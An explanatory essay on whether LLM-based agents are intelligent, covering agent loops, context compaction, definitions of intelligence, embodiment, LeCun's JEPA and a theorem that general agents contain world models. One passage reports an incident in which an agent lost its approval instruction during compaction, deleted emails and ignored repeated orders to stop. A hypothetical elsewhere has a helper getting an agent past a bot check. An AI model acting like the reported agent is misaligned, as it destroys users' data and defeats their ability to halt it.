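# Does Intelligence Require More Than an Agentic System? The World, Experience, Innate Structure and Self-Modification

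## What an agentic system is and what it is said to lack

An agentic system, or AI agent, is a trained model that software runs repeatedly on one task. On each pass, the model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the task is done. In nearly all current agents, the model is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. People use these systems to write and fix software, search the web, and handle mail, appointments and paperwork.

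Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a system of this kind is intelligent, or could become so through further improvement of the same design. Critics say the design lacks contact with a world, learning from experience, structure present before learning begins, and the ability to change itself. Defenders reply that agents already have these in some form, or do well enough without them. Some of the disagreement arises because writers use the words "intelligence" and "requires" differently. Some of it comes from the word "agent", because one person may be judging the model alone and another the model together with the software around it.

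### The loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a string of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again. Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, so that the probabilities match the training text as closely as possible. A shorter round of training usually follows, rewarding answers that people rate highly or that pass checks, such as tests of correctness. After that the weights normally stay fixed, however many people use the model.

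*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes an agent as running "the very same LLM inference" in a loop, where inference means running a trained model. The paper distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a developer sets the order of the steps in advance, whereas an agent's next step depends on the model's own output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

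Suppose that an architects' office runs such an agent, with access to the office mailbox, the calendar and a folder of files. On Monday an architect asks it to find a time next week to show a client, Ms Lindqvist, the new drawings. The agent then goes through the steps that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applied here to office work.

The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their descriptions, some facts about the computer the agent is working on, and the architect's request. The text that the model can see at a given moment is its context. The model first outputs a tool call, a request to search the mailbox for "Lindqvist". A model cannot open a mailbox, so the harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt,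 and sends it all back. The next output is a request to check the calendar, and the one after that is a request to email Ms Lindqvist, offering nine o'clock on Wednesday. She replies that she does not do mornings. The architect asks the agent to deal with the answer, the harness adds her reply to the context, and the model offers two o'clock instead. The turn ends when the model produces an ordinary message ("Booked for Wednesday at two") and no further tool call. Bolin observes that this message is often the less important output. In a coding agent the main product is the changed code, and here it is the calendar entry.

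Codex sends the entire history of the conversation again with every call. Each request is stateless, meaning that the model's server does not need to keep anything from the previous one. So the continuity of Monday's work lies in a growing text which the harness keeps and the model rereads. (The rereading is cheaper than it sounds, since the server can reuse earlier computation wherever the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did.)

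### When the context fills up

Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Anthropic's engineers report that even before the window is full, models recall information from the context less accurately as the number of tokens grows, which they call "context rot". They attribute this partly to the design of the network, which relates every token to every other, so that n tokens make n² pairs, and partly to training data that contains more short texts than long ones.

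The usual remedy is compaction. When the history passes a set length, the harness has it summarised and continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model compress the message history, keeping design decisions and unsolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. If the architects keep their agent busy all Monday, Ms Lindqvist's reply will be far back in the history by evening. If the summary leaves out "does not do mornings", the model will not see that preference that night.

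Something very similar happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing without approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. In Yue's account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, the agent "lost my original instruction" and began deleting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported having to stop it at the computer it was running on. Compaction explains why the agent skipped the approval step, but it does not by itself explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue sent several new messages ordering it to stop, so the harness or the model must have had another fault.

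A second remedy is for the agent to write notes to a file outside the context, which the harness or the agent loads later. In Anthropic's example, a Claude model playing the video game Pokémon kept tallies over thousands of steps, mapped the regions it had explored, and read its notes after each reset to continue. Users of Claude Code once had to save such notes themselves, but according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the system now saves relevant memories automatically and can share them across sessions.

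Several agents can also work at once. A lead agent keeps the plan and gives parts of the job to sub-agents, each with its own clean context. A sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, which keeps the lead agent's context short. But a sub-agent can miss details that the lead agent has. If it is asked to propose dates and isn't given the line about mornings, it may propose mornings.

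### What has changed by Tuesday

Suppose that on Monday the agent wrote one line in its notes. On Tuesday a different architect opens a new conversation and asks the agent to arrange a site visit with Ms Lindqvist.

| Part of the system | Monday | Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | As training left them | The same, number for number |
| Context | Included the client's reply | New, without the reply |
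| Notes file | Gained the line "Lindqvist: no mornings" | Still has the line, which the harness loads |
| Mailbox and calendar | Gained the reply and an appointment | Still hold both, for an agent that looks |

With the note in its context, the model proposes an afternoon time. Without the note, the agent may still find the reply if it happens to search the mailbox. If it doesn't find it, the model has the same weights and a similar request, so it will tend to propose nine o'clock again.

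Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, their word for the harness, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A separate term, X, is the temporary state of the current job, which the system usually discards when the job ends. Monday's conversation changed X, and the note changed Σ, since memory is part of it. Neither changed θ. On their definition, an agent improves itself only when signals from its own operation lead to a lasting change in θ or Σ, so the one-line note counts as self-improvement and the conversation does not.

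They also compare the two places where a lasting change can go. Updating weights is slow and expensive, but the effect is stable and spreads through everything the model does. Updating the scaffold is quick and easy to undo, but its effect depends on context. Ms Lindqvist's note helps only when the harness loads it. It will not make the agent better at guessing which new clients dislike mornings unless many such notes are loaded into one context and the model picks out a pattern. The boundary between context and weights is less sharp than the table suggests. Ren and colleagues point out that the intermediate values a model stores while reading a context work rather like temporary weights, so they treat in-context learning (getting better at a task from examples and results in the context) as a kind of learning in its own right.

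So has the system learned what Ms Lindqvist wants? The model has not, and the office's agent, notes included, has.

### Three definitions of intelligence

No experiment can show which definition of intelligence is correct. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) takes its method for comparing definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when a scientist replaces a loose everyday word with an exact one, the result is more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. He proposed judging it by how close it stays to ordinary use, how exact it is, how much research it leads to, and how simple it is. For example, when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, their concept of fish moved much further from ordinary use but became more useful.

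Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what was common to the definitions that psychologists and others had proposed. The result, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned into mathematics, is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". In their formula an agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that pay out a limited total reward. V is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment, and K is the environment's complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore weigh more than complicated ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it earns reward in just one complicated environment, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher.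 Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since K is not computable.

Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that turns the history so far into a next action, and they put no limits on how it works inside. The office agent, with its frozen weights, summaries and notes, fits this definition. Under it, lacking one of the four ingredients counts against the agent only if the agent earns less reward in some environment as a result.

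The AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from those it has met. Chollet separates an intelligent system, which has a state that feedback can update, from the skill program it produces. For example, a training algorithm for games is the system, and the finished network is the skill program. On a strict reading, a frozen language model is also a skill program. The office agent does update something, though, and Chollet's definition suggests testing it by how many Mondays it needs to learn not to annoy clients.

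Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) spells out the conditions. The system has too little storage and time, it must work in real time, and its designers do not fix the content of its tasks beforehand. It adapts by summarising past experience to predict what is coming and by dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. On this view, a program that starts each session in the same state, with no notes from earlier ones, is not intelligent, however good its work is. An agent that has a limited context window and takes notes comes closer to Wang's description than one might expect, since compacting its context is a way of dividing up a scarce resource.

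Legg and Hutter reject Wang's resource condition. If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, they say, the definition need not include them. If the limits are avoidable, they argue, people would have to call an extremely powerful machine unintelligent under the condition because it had resources to spare. They add that a smaller brain would not make a rat with human-level abilities seem cleverer than a human. Chollet says his definition is meant to be useful for building tests, and he does not claim it is the "one true" definition.

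### The four ingredients

The oldest demand is contact with a world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence requires a body, and Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, make a related case against present-day agents. They describe the behaviour of language-model agents as an "agentic facade" that works on bounded problems, often in virtual environments, and they trace intelligence to the constant interaction of perception, action, body and surroundings. They reserve true autonomy for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far means living things. The office agent meets Ms Lindqvist only as text in a mailbox, but it still gets responses from outside the model, as when it offered nine o'clock and was turned down.

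The best-known advocate of learning from experience is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of learning from reward), who wants systems to keep learning for as long as they run. The complaint is that the first row of the table above never changes. Ren and colleagues say a standard agent can adapt within a job, but its underlying capabilities stay within the bounds of its original setup.

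Chollet recommends that developers of general AI build in innate structure in the form of core knowledge, the few early concepts, such as objects and number, that some psychologists think humans are born with. He holds that a system without them would learn human tasks far less efficiently than a human does. The idea of innate structure is awkward to apply to an agent built on a language model, because before the agent starts work its weights already contain the results of training on more text than any person could read. If innate structure is whatever shapes a learner before its own experience begins, the agent has an enormous amount of it, though of a kind that no newborn has.

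The longest-standing advocate of self-modification is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of Ren's co-authors, who has worked since 1987 on systems that alter how they learn. His Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will bring more reward. The office agent edits a notes file but not the rule it uses to decide what to record, although an agent with access to its own harness could in principle change that rule too.

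### Three senses of "requires"

To say that intelligence requires one of these things may be a claim about the meaning of the word, just as a triangle requires three sides by definition. Wang's claim that intelligence requires adaptation is of this kind. No achievement by a system that never adapts could refute it, because a critic would have to show that another definition is more satisfactory by tests like Carnap's. For Franceschelli and Musolesi, whether agents are creative also depends on how one judges creativity. They find that agents are creative up to a point if judged by what they make, but lack important parts of creativity if judged by the process and the person behind it. Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by what an agent does, and their position is "simply to not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside".

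A claim that an ingredient is needed to *produce* intelligence is different, and evidence can refute it. An oven is needed to make bread but isn't part of the loaf. The claim that no learner will reach human-like ability unless its designers build in the idea of an object would be refuted by one system that got there without it. Chollet's milder point about efficiency could still be true, since that system might have needed a thousand times more practice than a child. It also matters at what stage the ingredient is involved. The text used to train the office agent came from people who had bodies and years of experience, so the agent may depend on bodily experience without having had any.

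The remaining sense concerns progress. A critic can accept that the office agent is intelligent, and that building it did not require the missing ingredient, and still expect its performance to stall. After five years, the agent might have notes on four thousand clients. The file no longer fits into the context, or fits so tightly that recall suffers, and the harness has to load a selection of lines that may omit relevant ones. The critic may say that only learning in the weights will improve performance beyond this point.

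Evidence for such a claim has to come from performance over time, and a limit in one generation of models may disappear in the next. Anthropic's engineers removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for their newer models and measured no loss on their coding tests, although the older models had needed many of the removed rules to avoid errors. But in their earlier essay, the company's engineers wrote that cluttered and irrelevant content would probably remain a problem for context windows of every size for the foreseeable future, at least when users want the strongest performance.

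## Arguments from philosophy and biology

A notes file that outgrows the context is a problem that better engineering may solve. Other critics of agents think the obstacle to intelligence lies in the nature of computer programs or in the kind of data they learn from. Some of their arguments would rule out intelligence in any program, while others apply only to language models trained on text.

### Organisms that make themselves

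The most sweeping case comes from the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Jaeger counts seven abilities as the minimum for general intelligence: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Algorithms, in his view, can manage reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, and none of the rest. His argument runs roughly like this:

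- A system with general intelligence sets its own goals and copes with situations that nobody has defined for it.
- Only a system that makes itself has goals of its own.
- Only a system whose symbols and physical parts produce each other meets the world directly, and so faces undefined problems at all.
- Programs on digital computers do not make themselves, and engineers deliberately keep software apart from hardware.
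- So no program of this kind will have general intelligence, however large it is.

Self-making is called autopoiesis. In a living cell, metabolism produces proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the cell's tightly regulated interior, and that interior depends on a membrane and on transport proteins that metabolism produced. Each process keeps the others going and also limits what they can do. The cell must constantly spend energy on this, and it dies if it stops. Jaeger concludes that a cell has a goal nobody gave it, staying alive, and that its other goals follow from that one. A bacterium, for example, swims towards nutrients because it needs them to stay alive. The office agent has nothing comparable, because the architects can erase it on Friday, reload it on Monday, and it will work as well as before.

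Jaeger's point about symbols and matter also starts from the cell. DNA is a code, since particular sequences stand for particular building blocks of protein. But the enzymes that read DNA are themselves made from its instructions, and they take their shape by folding, a physical process that the code does not specify. A cell's "hardware" and "software" therefore continually make each other. Engineers keep the two separate in computers so that the same machine can run any program. For Jaeger, then, putting a program into a robot such as a driverless car changes little. The car fails his requirement, as a chatbot does, because people still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

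Undefined problems belong to what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a large world. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a starting state, a target state and a finite set of steps that might connect them. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and a creature has to work out what matters before it has a problem to solve. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this in general. To search for the relevant facts, a program must know where to search, which is already a judgement of relevance, which calls for another search, and so on without end. (The big world hypothesis in reinforcement learning also starts from a world far larger than the learner, but its advocates conclude that the learner should never stop learning.)

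Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-making. The mathematician John von Neumann designed self-reproducing patterns on a grid of simple cells, and later researchers wrote programs that change their own rules as they run. Jaeger also accepts that programs outdo people at chess, scheduling and long mathematical proofs, so success at those tasks does not count against his argument. But he argues that a simulated organism would still not be alive, partly because it would not build the hardware it runs on.

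Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, doubts that this matters. In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* he treats life and intelligence as forms of computation, and argues that intelligence is the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future, whatever the material. He and his colleagues filled a computer's memory with short strings of random code, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result and split them again. After many rounds, programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over, although nobody had set that as a goal. The experiment weakens Jaeger's claim that the purposes of software always come from outside. Still, people built the computer and kept it running, and copying itself is a much simpler task for a program than arranging a meeting.

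Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, dispute the link between goals and life. They argue that organisms needed intelligence because survival is a long and difficult goal in a rich, changing environment, and that another goal of similar difficulty could also require intelligence. They also hold that inventing new goals is a feature of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general, so an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively.

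The two sides here disagree mostly about what the word "intelligence" means. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) explicitly defines intelligence in biological terms, as the ability to survive, and holds that a tool has only the borrowed intelligence of whoever designed or uses it. On that definition the office agent is not intelligent, and no improvement in its work could make it so. Bruiger accepts the odd result that every living species is intelligent simply because it is alive. The definition therefore counts a bacterium as intelligent but not a program that beats every human chess player, which by Carnap's tests is far from ordinary use. Bruiger is also unsure that anyone should want an AI that meets the definition, since it would have a will of its own and people might lose control of it.

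The claim about undefined problems is easier to check. The architect's request to deal with Ms Lindqvist's answer could have meant a later hour, another day or a phone call, and the agent chose sensibly. People routinely give agents instructions this loose, often with sensible results. Jaeger could answer that the model only reuses judgements of relevance that people left in text. That is plausible, but a bacterium did not work out which chemicals are food either; evolution built that in. Jaeger thinks that nothing can be relevant to a system with nothing to lose. Even if he is right, such a system may still pick out what is relevant to Ms Lindqvist.

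### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks also started from biology, but his goal was to build robots. Many robots of the 1980s used their sensors to construct an internal model of a room, planned a route through the model, and then moved. They were slow, and the model went out of date as soon as somebody moved a chair. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks argued that a robot that senses its surroundings often enough does not need a stored copy of them, because the world holds every detail and is always up to date.

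Brooks also argued from evolution. Life took more than three billion years to produce animals that could see and move about well, while the development from early humans to agriculture, writing and expert knowledge took only a few million. He thought perception and movement must therefore be the hard part, and language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and move. So he built robots with no central map, in layers that each connected sensing directly to action. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it had detected.

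The time natural selection took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard engineers will find it to build, and language models have reversed the order Brooks expected. They learned to write fluent prose without first learning to see or walk, although they learned from text written by people who could do both. Brooks's argument may still hold as a claim about where intelligence originally comes from, but it is no longer a good guide to the order in which a machine must acquire its abilities.

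His advice to look instead of remembering has held up better. An agent follows it when it opens the calendar before proposing a time instead of relying on yesterday's copy, or when it has no note about Ms Lindqvist but searches the mailbox and finds her reply. But looking works only for information that already exists. If the architects want a site visit in three weeks and the builders usually run late, the agent has to predict how far the building work will have progressed, because no file contains the answer yet.

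Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He argued that operating systems and databases are also real environments, where researchers can run experiments with less money, effort and expertise. By this standard, the office agent already operates in a world, because other people act in the mailbox independently of it and it can't take back an email sent to the wrong client.

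### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan defend a stronger claim than Etzioni's, because theirs is about intelligence itself and not just how to study it. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict signals, understands causes and learns from experience. They ask whether each of these four traits requires a body or grounding, by which they mean a consistent tie between symbols and things outside the symbols.

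One argument is that motivation needs grounding, because an agent with a goal must rank some states as better than others, and symbols alone don't provide a ranking. Prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models have learned to predict text well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe the results in an environment with consistent rules, though that environment may be digital. To learn from experience, an agent needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs have done this without bodies, for example by playing chess and Go against themselves until they surpassed every human player. So intelligence requires grounding, and a body is only one way to get it.

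They then imagine an agent like the office agent but with more freedom. It is a language model on a server, with tools, files that serve as its memory, and internet access. A cooperative person sets its goals, answers its questions and carries out its direct instructions, such as getting past a website's bot check, but contributes no ideas. The person asks it to earn a certain sum of money in a fixed time. The agent reviews its tools and offers to fix code and process data. It writes small programs and charges for access to them, compares what each line of business brings in, and expands the better ones. Ma and Narayanan assume that computing and energy are free.

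This argument is weaker evidence than the previous one because it describes what the agent could do if somebody built it optimally, and critics doubt that anybody can. The helper also gives the agent more than it first seems, including a legal identity and the ability to see. But the customers are a good example of grounding. If nobody pays for the agent's software, that is a fact about the world outside the model, and the agent cannot change that by arguing.

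Ma and Narayanan's argument holds if one accepts their list of four properties. Jaeger's list includes setting one's own goals and theirs does not, which accounts for much of the disagreement. They reply that physical intuition may need a body, but intelligence does not need physical intuition. This reply is weaker under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, because an agent that cannot tell whether a shelf will hold a box of drawings will earn less reward in environments with shelves. Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a consistent digital world as rich as the physical one is hard to build.

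### Learning about causes

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) argues in *Free Agents* that an agent has to act in order to understand causes. New Savanna's *Intelligence requires agency* (2023) reproduces the passage. Observation can show that Y always follows X but not that X causes Y, because the case that would settle it, in which X doesn't happen and everything else stays the same, often never occurs. To find out, somebody has to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. Mitchell concludes that general intelligence, which needs causal knowledge, will not arise in systems that "only passively receive data".

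Suppose the architects' records show fewer cancellations among clients who got a reminder the day before. Reminders may prevent cancellations, or the architects may only remind the clients they get on with, who would have come anyway. Ten thousand more records of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, but sending reminders to half the clients, chosen by coin toss, would settle it within a few months.

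The logic is sound for cases like that one, but the conclusion about AI needs more support. Yann LeCun points out in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that astronomers cannot move planets, yet they have built models that are "kind of causal" and predict orbits very well. More importantly, a good deal of text reports interventions that other people made. A medical student who reads the results of a drug trial learns what the drug does without giving it to anyone, and a language model trained on the same report is in a similar position. Someone had to intervene, but the learner didn't have to be the one who did. Learning from reports cannot answer a question nobody has tested, such as whether reminders work on these particular clients.

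New Savanna adds that training already contains a small kind of agency, because the model guesses the next word and the training process corrects it. This is not intervention in Mitchell's sense, because the guess doesn't change what the next word is. The agent's offer of nine o'clock, however, did change what Ms Lindqvist wrote back.

Much of Mitchell's argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent in a loop, and Mitchell says that software acting in simulated environments might be enough. Ma and Narayanan cite several systems in which language models performed better once they could use tools and see the results. This leaves the question from Monday's note of how long the agent keeps what it finds out.

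### Predicting sensory data

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. But he regards large language models as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

LeCun reasons that an intelligent system must predict the effects of its actions so that it can plan. The physical world is continuous and noisy, and much of what a camera records is unpredictable in detail. Generative models, including language models, learn to predict every detail of their input. That works for text because the number of possible next words is finite, and the model can give each a probability. He says nobody knows how to do the equivalent for video, so a system must learn in some other way if it is to understand the physical world.

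A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs to output 100,000 probabilities. By contrast, a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. There are therefore 256^196,608 possible pictures, a number with more than 470,000 digits.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It forms part of the larger design that LeCun (2022) set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. An encoder E turns an observation x into a list of numbers, E(x), which is the system's abstract description of it. A predictor P then tries to work out the description of the next observation x′, given an action a if there is one. Training reduces the error

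‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖².

The system never has to reproduce x′ itself. In a video of a road, the encoder can drop the flutter of the leaves, which nobody could predict, and keep the position of the oncoming car. LeCun compares this with the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts pressure without using the position of each molecule. But the encoder can collapse, meaning that it outputs the same numbers whatever it sees, so the error is zero and the system has learned nothing. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a version in which the target E(x′) comes from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's.

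A predictor that takes actions into account is a world model, and a system can plan with it. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome has the description closest to the picture's. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* outlines a complete design with six modules: the world model, perception, memory, an actor that proposes actions, a cost module that scores them, and a configurator that sets up the others for the task.

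Meta built a system on these lines called V-JEPA 2. According to the research abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the researchers trained it first on video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and used it to control robot arms in two laboratories. The arms picked up objects and placed them as shown in a goal picture, although the researchers had collected no data from those robots there. The system's main drawback, according to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), is that it has to search afresh through possible actions while it is running.

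This is good evidence that JEPA can work, but it doesn't rule out token prediction. A model can avoid assigning a probability to every possible picture by cutting the picture into patches, matching each patch to one of a limited set of codes, and predicting the codes in turn, as it would predict words. LeCun says this method "doesn't work that well", but other results are more favorable. According to the *World Models* survey, a game-playing system called DreamerV2 did better on Atari games with discrete codes than with continuous ones, and a driving model called GAIA-1 uses nine billion parameters to predict video tokens. However, the survey also reports that the coding step loses fine spatial detail.

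*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) compared token-based and continuous models in 2D and 3D environments built for the study. In the 2D environment, the token models produced valid sequences of events more often and with less training compute, especially where chance played a part. They were also better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave to possible events were more accurate. They also did better in a 3D maze, even when the encoding lost detail. These findings count against the claim that discrete prediction cannot handle visual data or chance. They don't settle the comparison with JEPA, because the continuous models were mostly diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step and which LeCun also rejects. The maze was also much more orderly than a real street.

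LeCun also argues that video offers plenty to learn from. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his estimate that the public text on the internet totals about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. If the child is awake twelve hours a day, that is about 1.6 million bytes a second. Bytes are a crude measure because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, but the comparison shows that a child manages with very little text.

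LeCun objects that a pure language model produces an answer token by token without searching for the best one. He grants that newer systems generate many candidates and pick among them, which he calls a "very primitive" form of search. An agent in a loop can also try something and see what happens, which works when mistakes are easy to correct. If the office agent searches the mailbox for the wrong word, it can search again. But it cannot unsend an email, so it needs to predict the result beforehand, whether in words or in some more abstract form. LeCun's claim is thus a forecast that language models will stall, and a better language model could refute it.

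### Whether the agent is the right model

Gardner and Baulin (2025) ask whether researchers should be trying to build agents at all, and sort systems into three kinds. Agentic systems, which include language-model agents, give the impression of acting on their own goals. Agential systems produce themselves, and so far only organisms do this. Non-agentic systems are tools that give no impression of having their own goals. In the architects' office, the agent is agentic, Ms Lindqvist is agential and the calendar is non-agentic.

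Gardner and Baulin argue that nobody has defined "agent" well. Broad definitions include thermostats and even soap bubbles, and narrower ones depend on notions such as intention that are hard to measure. They also argue that describing a language model as having beliefs or plans adds nothing to the mathematics of what the network computes, and may steer research towards copying human beings. As alternatives, they point to systems in which no single part is clever. Ants following simple local rules produce organised colonies, clusters of living cells known as Xenobots can move about and push objects, and some engineered materials sense and respond without any central controller. Intelligence might likewise arise as a property of a whole system that has no obvious agent inside it.

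However, engineers can improve a loop with tools whatever they call it, so the vagueness of the word does not show that the design is limited. Gardner and Baulin also acknowledge that their own term, "agential system", is hard to define and measure, that it may turn out to mean little more than many agents working together, and that systems without a central controller could be harder to explain and control. They warn against abandoning agent designs before anyone has tested an alternative thoroughly. They distinguish agentic from agential systems by self-making, so anyone who rejects Jaeger's account of goals has little reason to think that this distinction separates intelligent systems from the rest.

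### Continual learning and consciousness

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that continual learning is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. He holds that a scientific theory of consciousness must make predictions that evidence could contradict and must do more than restate how a system behaves. A vast lookup table could give the same answers as a language model with fixed weights, and researchers have only behaviour to judge by. A theory that calls the model conscious but not the table therefore conflicts with the evidence, and a theory that calls both conscious merely restates their behaviour. Hoel concludes that no acceptable theory can count the model as conscious. Theories based on continual learning escape the problem because no fixed table can replace a system that keeps changing with experience. Feeding the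 conversation back into the model does not exempt it, because the same text would still produce the same probabilities. The blogger jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that the proof simply assumes that two major positions are false: illusionism, on which conscious experience is not what it seems, and interactionist dualism, on which a non-physical mind acts on the body. Hoel's argument is about consciousness rather than intelligence. It works only if the model and the table behave identically, in which case Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same score. Hoel himself speaks of language models' intelligence while denying that they are conscious. He suspects that their trouble with unfamiliar problems comes from a lack of consciousness, but the proof does not establish that.

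## Mathematical results on world models and on worlds too large to learn

Brooks held that a robot can use the world itself as its model. LeCun holds that a system must predict the effects of its actions before it can plan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) settled part of this disagreement in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals already holds the information needed to predict its environment, regardless of its design or training.

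### The theorem

The proof concerns a simplified world called a controlled Markov process, with finitely many states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with fixed probability P_ss′(a). The agent can always see the current state, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

Suppose the architects' agent often has to phone a building site. In state s the line is free, action a is to ring the site, and in state s′ the foreman has answered. The foreman answers 35% of calls, so P_ss′(a) = 0.35. When a call ends, the line is free again.

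The simplest goal is to reach a state now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these in a fixed order make a longer goal, whose depth, n, is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In the researchers' example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

No real agent is perfect, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ between 0 and 1. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. A world model here means a table of estimates, P̂_ss′(a), for all the probabilities. According to the theorem, anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch what it does can work out a table in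 which every entry satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is short for P_ss′(a). The left side is the error of the estimate. The term P(1 − P) is largest for an even chance and zero for a certainty. The error bound shrinks when the agent can manage longer goals (a larger n) or fails less often (a smaller δ). For the foreman, with n = 41 and δ = 0.4, the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.14. With n = 4,001 it can be wrong by at most 0.014. For any δ short of 1, a large enough n makes the bound as small as one likes, so even an agent that often fails must hold an accurate model if it has a reasonable success rate on very long goals.

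### Reading a probability out of an agent's choices

To find the 35% chance that the foreman answers a call, a researcher gives the agent a choice between two goals, each involving 20 calls to the site. If the agent opens the calendar first, it succeeds if the foreman answers at most k of the calls. If it opens the mailbox first, it succeeds if the foreman answers more than k. The agent cannot make the foreman answer, so its first action shows which outcome it judged likelier.

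| k | Chance of at most k answers | Chance of more than k answers | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Mailbox |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Mailbox |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | Calendar |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Calendar |

The researcher raises k from 0 upwards. A perfect agent switches from the mailbox to the calendar at k = 7, and 7 divided by 20 is 0.35. In general the switch comes at the median number of answers, which lies within one call of the average, so 20 calls give the probability to within 0.05. (Each call adds two steps to the goal, reaching the line and ringing, then getting the outcome. With the opening action, 20 calls make a depth of 41.)

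An agent with δ = 0.4 may also choose the less likely goal if that goal's chance is at least 60% of the other's, which is true only at k = 6 and k = 7. It can therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome fills in the whole table.

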